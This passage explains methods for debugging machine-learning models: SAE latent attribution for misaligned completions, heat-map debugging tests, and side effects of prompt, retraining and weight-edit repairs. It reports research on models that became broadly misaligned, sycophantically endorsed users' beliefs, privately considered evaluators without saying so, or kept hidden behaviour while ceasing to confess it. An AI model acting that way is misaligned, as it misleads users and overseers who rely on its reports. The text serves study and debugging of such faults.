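In some cases the developer already knows what the model does wrong and wants to know which part of its internal state is responsible. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), who work at OpenAI, describe a method for this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and score each entry in an SAE's dictionary for each answer:

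δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the entry's direction, a is the model's state at a token of the prompt, and ā is the average state over many prompts. The gradient g is how fast the loss, the negative log of the answer's probability, changes with the state. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the state's component along d returned to its average.

If g·d is −0.1 for the bad answer and the state is 4 above average along d, then δ is 0.4, so returning the state to the average would make the bad answer about a third less likely. If δ is 0.1 for the acceptable answer, the difference of 0.3 measures how much the entry contributes specifically to the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. Their SAE typically has two million entries, and with the formula they don't have to run the model separately for each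 entry.

Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then become *misaligned* more broadly, behaving badly on other subjects too. They used 35 pairs of answers from this model and 148 from the second, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they took the 100 entries with the largest differences and tested them by steering. Many of these changed the behaviour more than random entries typically did.

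The same entry came first in both cases. It responded to emotional political argument, and strengthening it made a normal model write in a provocative, aggressive way. Misaligned answers rose by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent, more than with any other entry tested. This is good evidence that strengthening the entry can cause both behaviours, but it doesn't show that the two models went wrong for the same reason, because a strong push towards extreme language might produce many kinds of bad answer.

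The method also found more effective entries than an earlier method, which looked for the largest differences in activation between the faulty model and a normal one. But both methods use SAEs, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't compare them with anything simpler. In the first case, reading the training data would have revealed the inaccurate health advice at once, but wouldn't have explained why it affected other subjects. OpenAI has also found it useful to read the reasoning of models that write it out, but warns that this may not remain useful and that other models have no written reasoning.

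Developers have begun to use such tools before releasing a model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical investigative tools. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the company also used natural language autoencoders in its audit, and the results suggested that models sometimes think about the evaluator without saying so. Reading a model's answers can't reveal suspicions it never writes down, but in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this method detected written suspicions more often than the autoencoder did.

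### Which planted bugs do heat maps reveal?

A tool can respond to a bug without helping anyone notice it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps from 15 attribution methods respond to bugs in image classifiers and whether they help people notice those bugs. For their main experiment, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97 per cent of them correctly with no animal in the picture.

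The heat maps did highlight the background. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that marked only the background, on a scale where identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, but some of that agreement was guaranteed because the target's pattern came from a heat map of the background alone.

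They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Planted bug | What the heat maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the answer | Most highlighted the background | Gave mixed ratings, and some recommended the model |
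| Wrong labels on some training images | Almost the same picture with right and wrong labels | Rejected the model, mostly because of its predictions |
| Random weights in the top layer | Some methods barely changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Images of a kind the model had not learned | Often looked normal | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The testers were good at rejecting models that named the wrong breed, but they hardly needed a heat map for that. They were least certain about the background bug, although the heat maps showed it more clearly than the others. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the normal model and the model that relied on backgrounds. But most people know something about dogs, and testers who couldn't judge the predictions themselves might pay more attention to the heat maps.

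The testers also had to discover for themselves that something was wrong. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations often confirm a misleading cue that people already suspect, but seem to work poorly when the cue is unexpected.

Influence functions can help find wrong labels in the training data because they estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a 2017 experiment in which Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples, then used influence functions to find many of them. A heat map can't identify a particular mistake in the training data because it shows which part of the input mattered.

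### Repairs and their side effects

Changing the prompt is the easiest repair to make and to reverse, but it only helps where people use the new prompt. It may also solve less than it seems to. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt raised average scores but didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to the separator.

Retraining changes the model that handles every prompt, so a repair might also affect answers on other subjects, as training on inaccurate health information did in OpenAI's study. It is therefore risky to test only the examples that led to the repair.

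Retraining can also remove a symptom without fixing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess to their hidden behaviour. The models then confessed much less often, but all of them still showed that behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. A developer who only asked such a model about its behaviour might have believed the problem was gone.

A direct edit changes activations or weights without further training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suppressed single SAE entries in the misaligned model, and many of these changes improved its answers. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, honesty steering added the average difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers to the model's activations at every token. This often made the models produce false admissions of faults, which misled the investigating agent.

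For edits to weights, some side effects follow from the arithmetic. Suppose a weight matrix W turns the activations k for "The Eiffel Tower is in" into an output that leads to "Paris", and an engineer wants the output v, which leads to "Rome". The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

The new matrix turns k into exactly v, but it also changes the output for any other activations k′ by (v − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). If k′ has the same length as k and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the output moves by half the intended change. That is useful if k′ comes from a paraphrase of the same sentence, but harmful if it comes from a sentence about the Louvre. Tests of such edits therefore need to cover both paraphrases and related facts that should stay the same.

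The side effects of edits also add up. In the compressing step of a Llama MLP block, k has 14,336 entries, so two random vectors of activations have a typical cosine of about 1/120. If activations were random, one edit would hardly disturb an unrelated fact, but 10,000 edits of equal size in random directions would together typically disturb it 84 per cent as much as one intended change. Real activations resemble each other more than random vectors do, so the damage could be greater. More careful methods choose edits that disturb common activations less, but they can't avoid every overlap.

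Later layers may also compensate for an edit, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found. Suppressing a component that contributes to a fault could therefore reduce the fault much less than the component's measured contribution suggests.

A correct repair can also change behaviour that was not faulty. When Anthropic replaced its approximate routine for choosing tokens with an exact one, some tokens near the cut-off moved in or out of the set that the software samples from. The company advised that, in rare cases, users might benefit from adjusting their own cut-off. To check for side effects, a developer can run the old and new models on ordinary prompts, measure the KL divergence between their outputs, and count the answers that change. If the developer finds no harmful change in 300 randomly chosen prompts, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such changes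 affect fewer than about 1 per cent of similar prompts.
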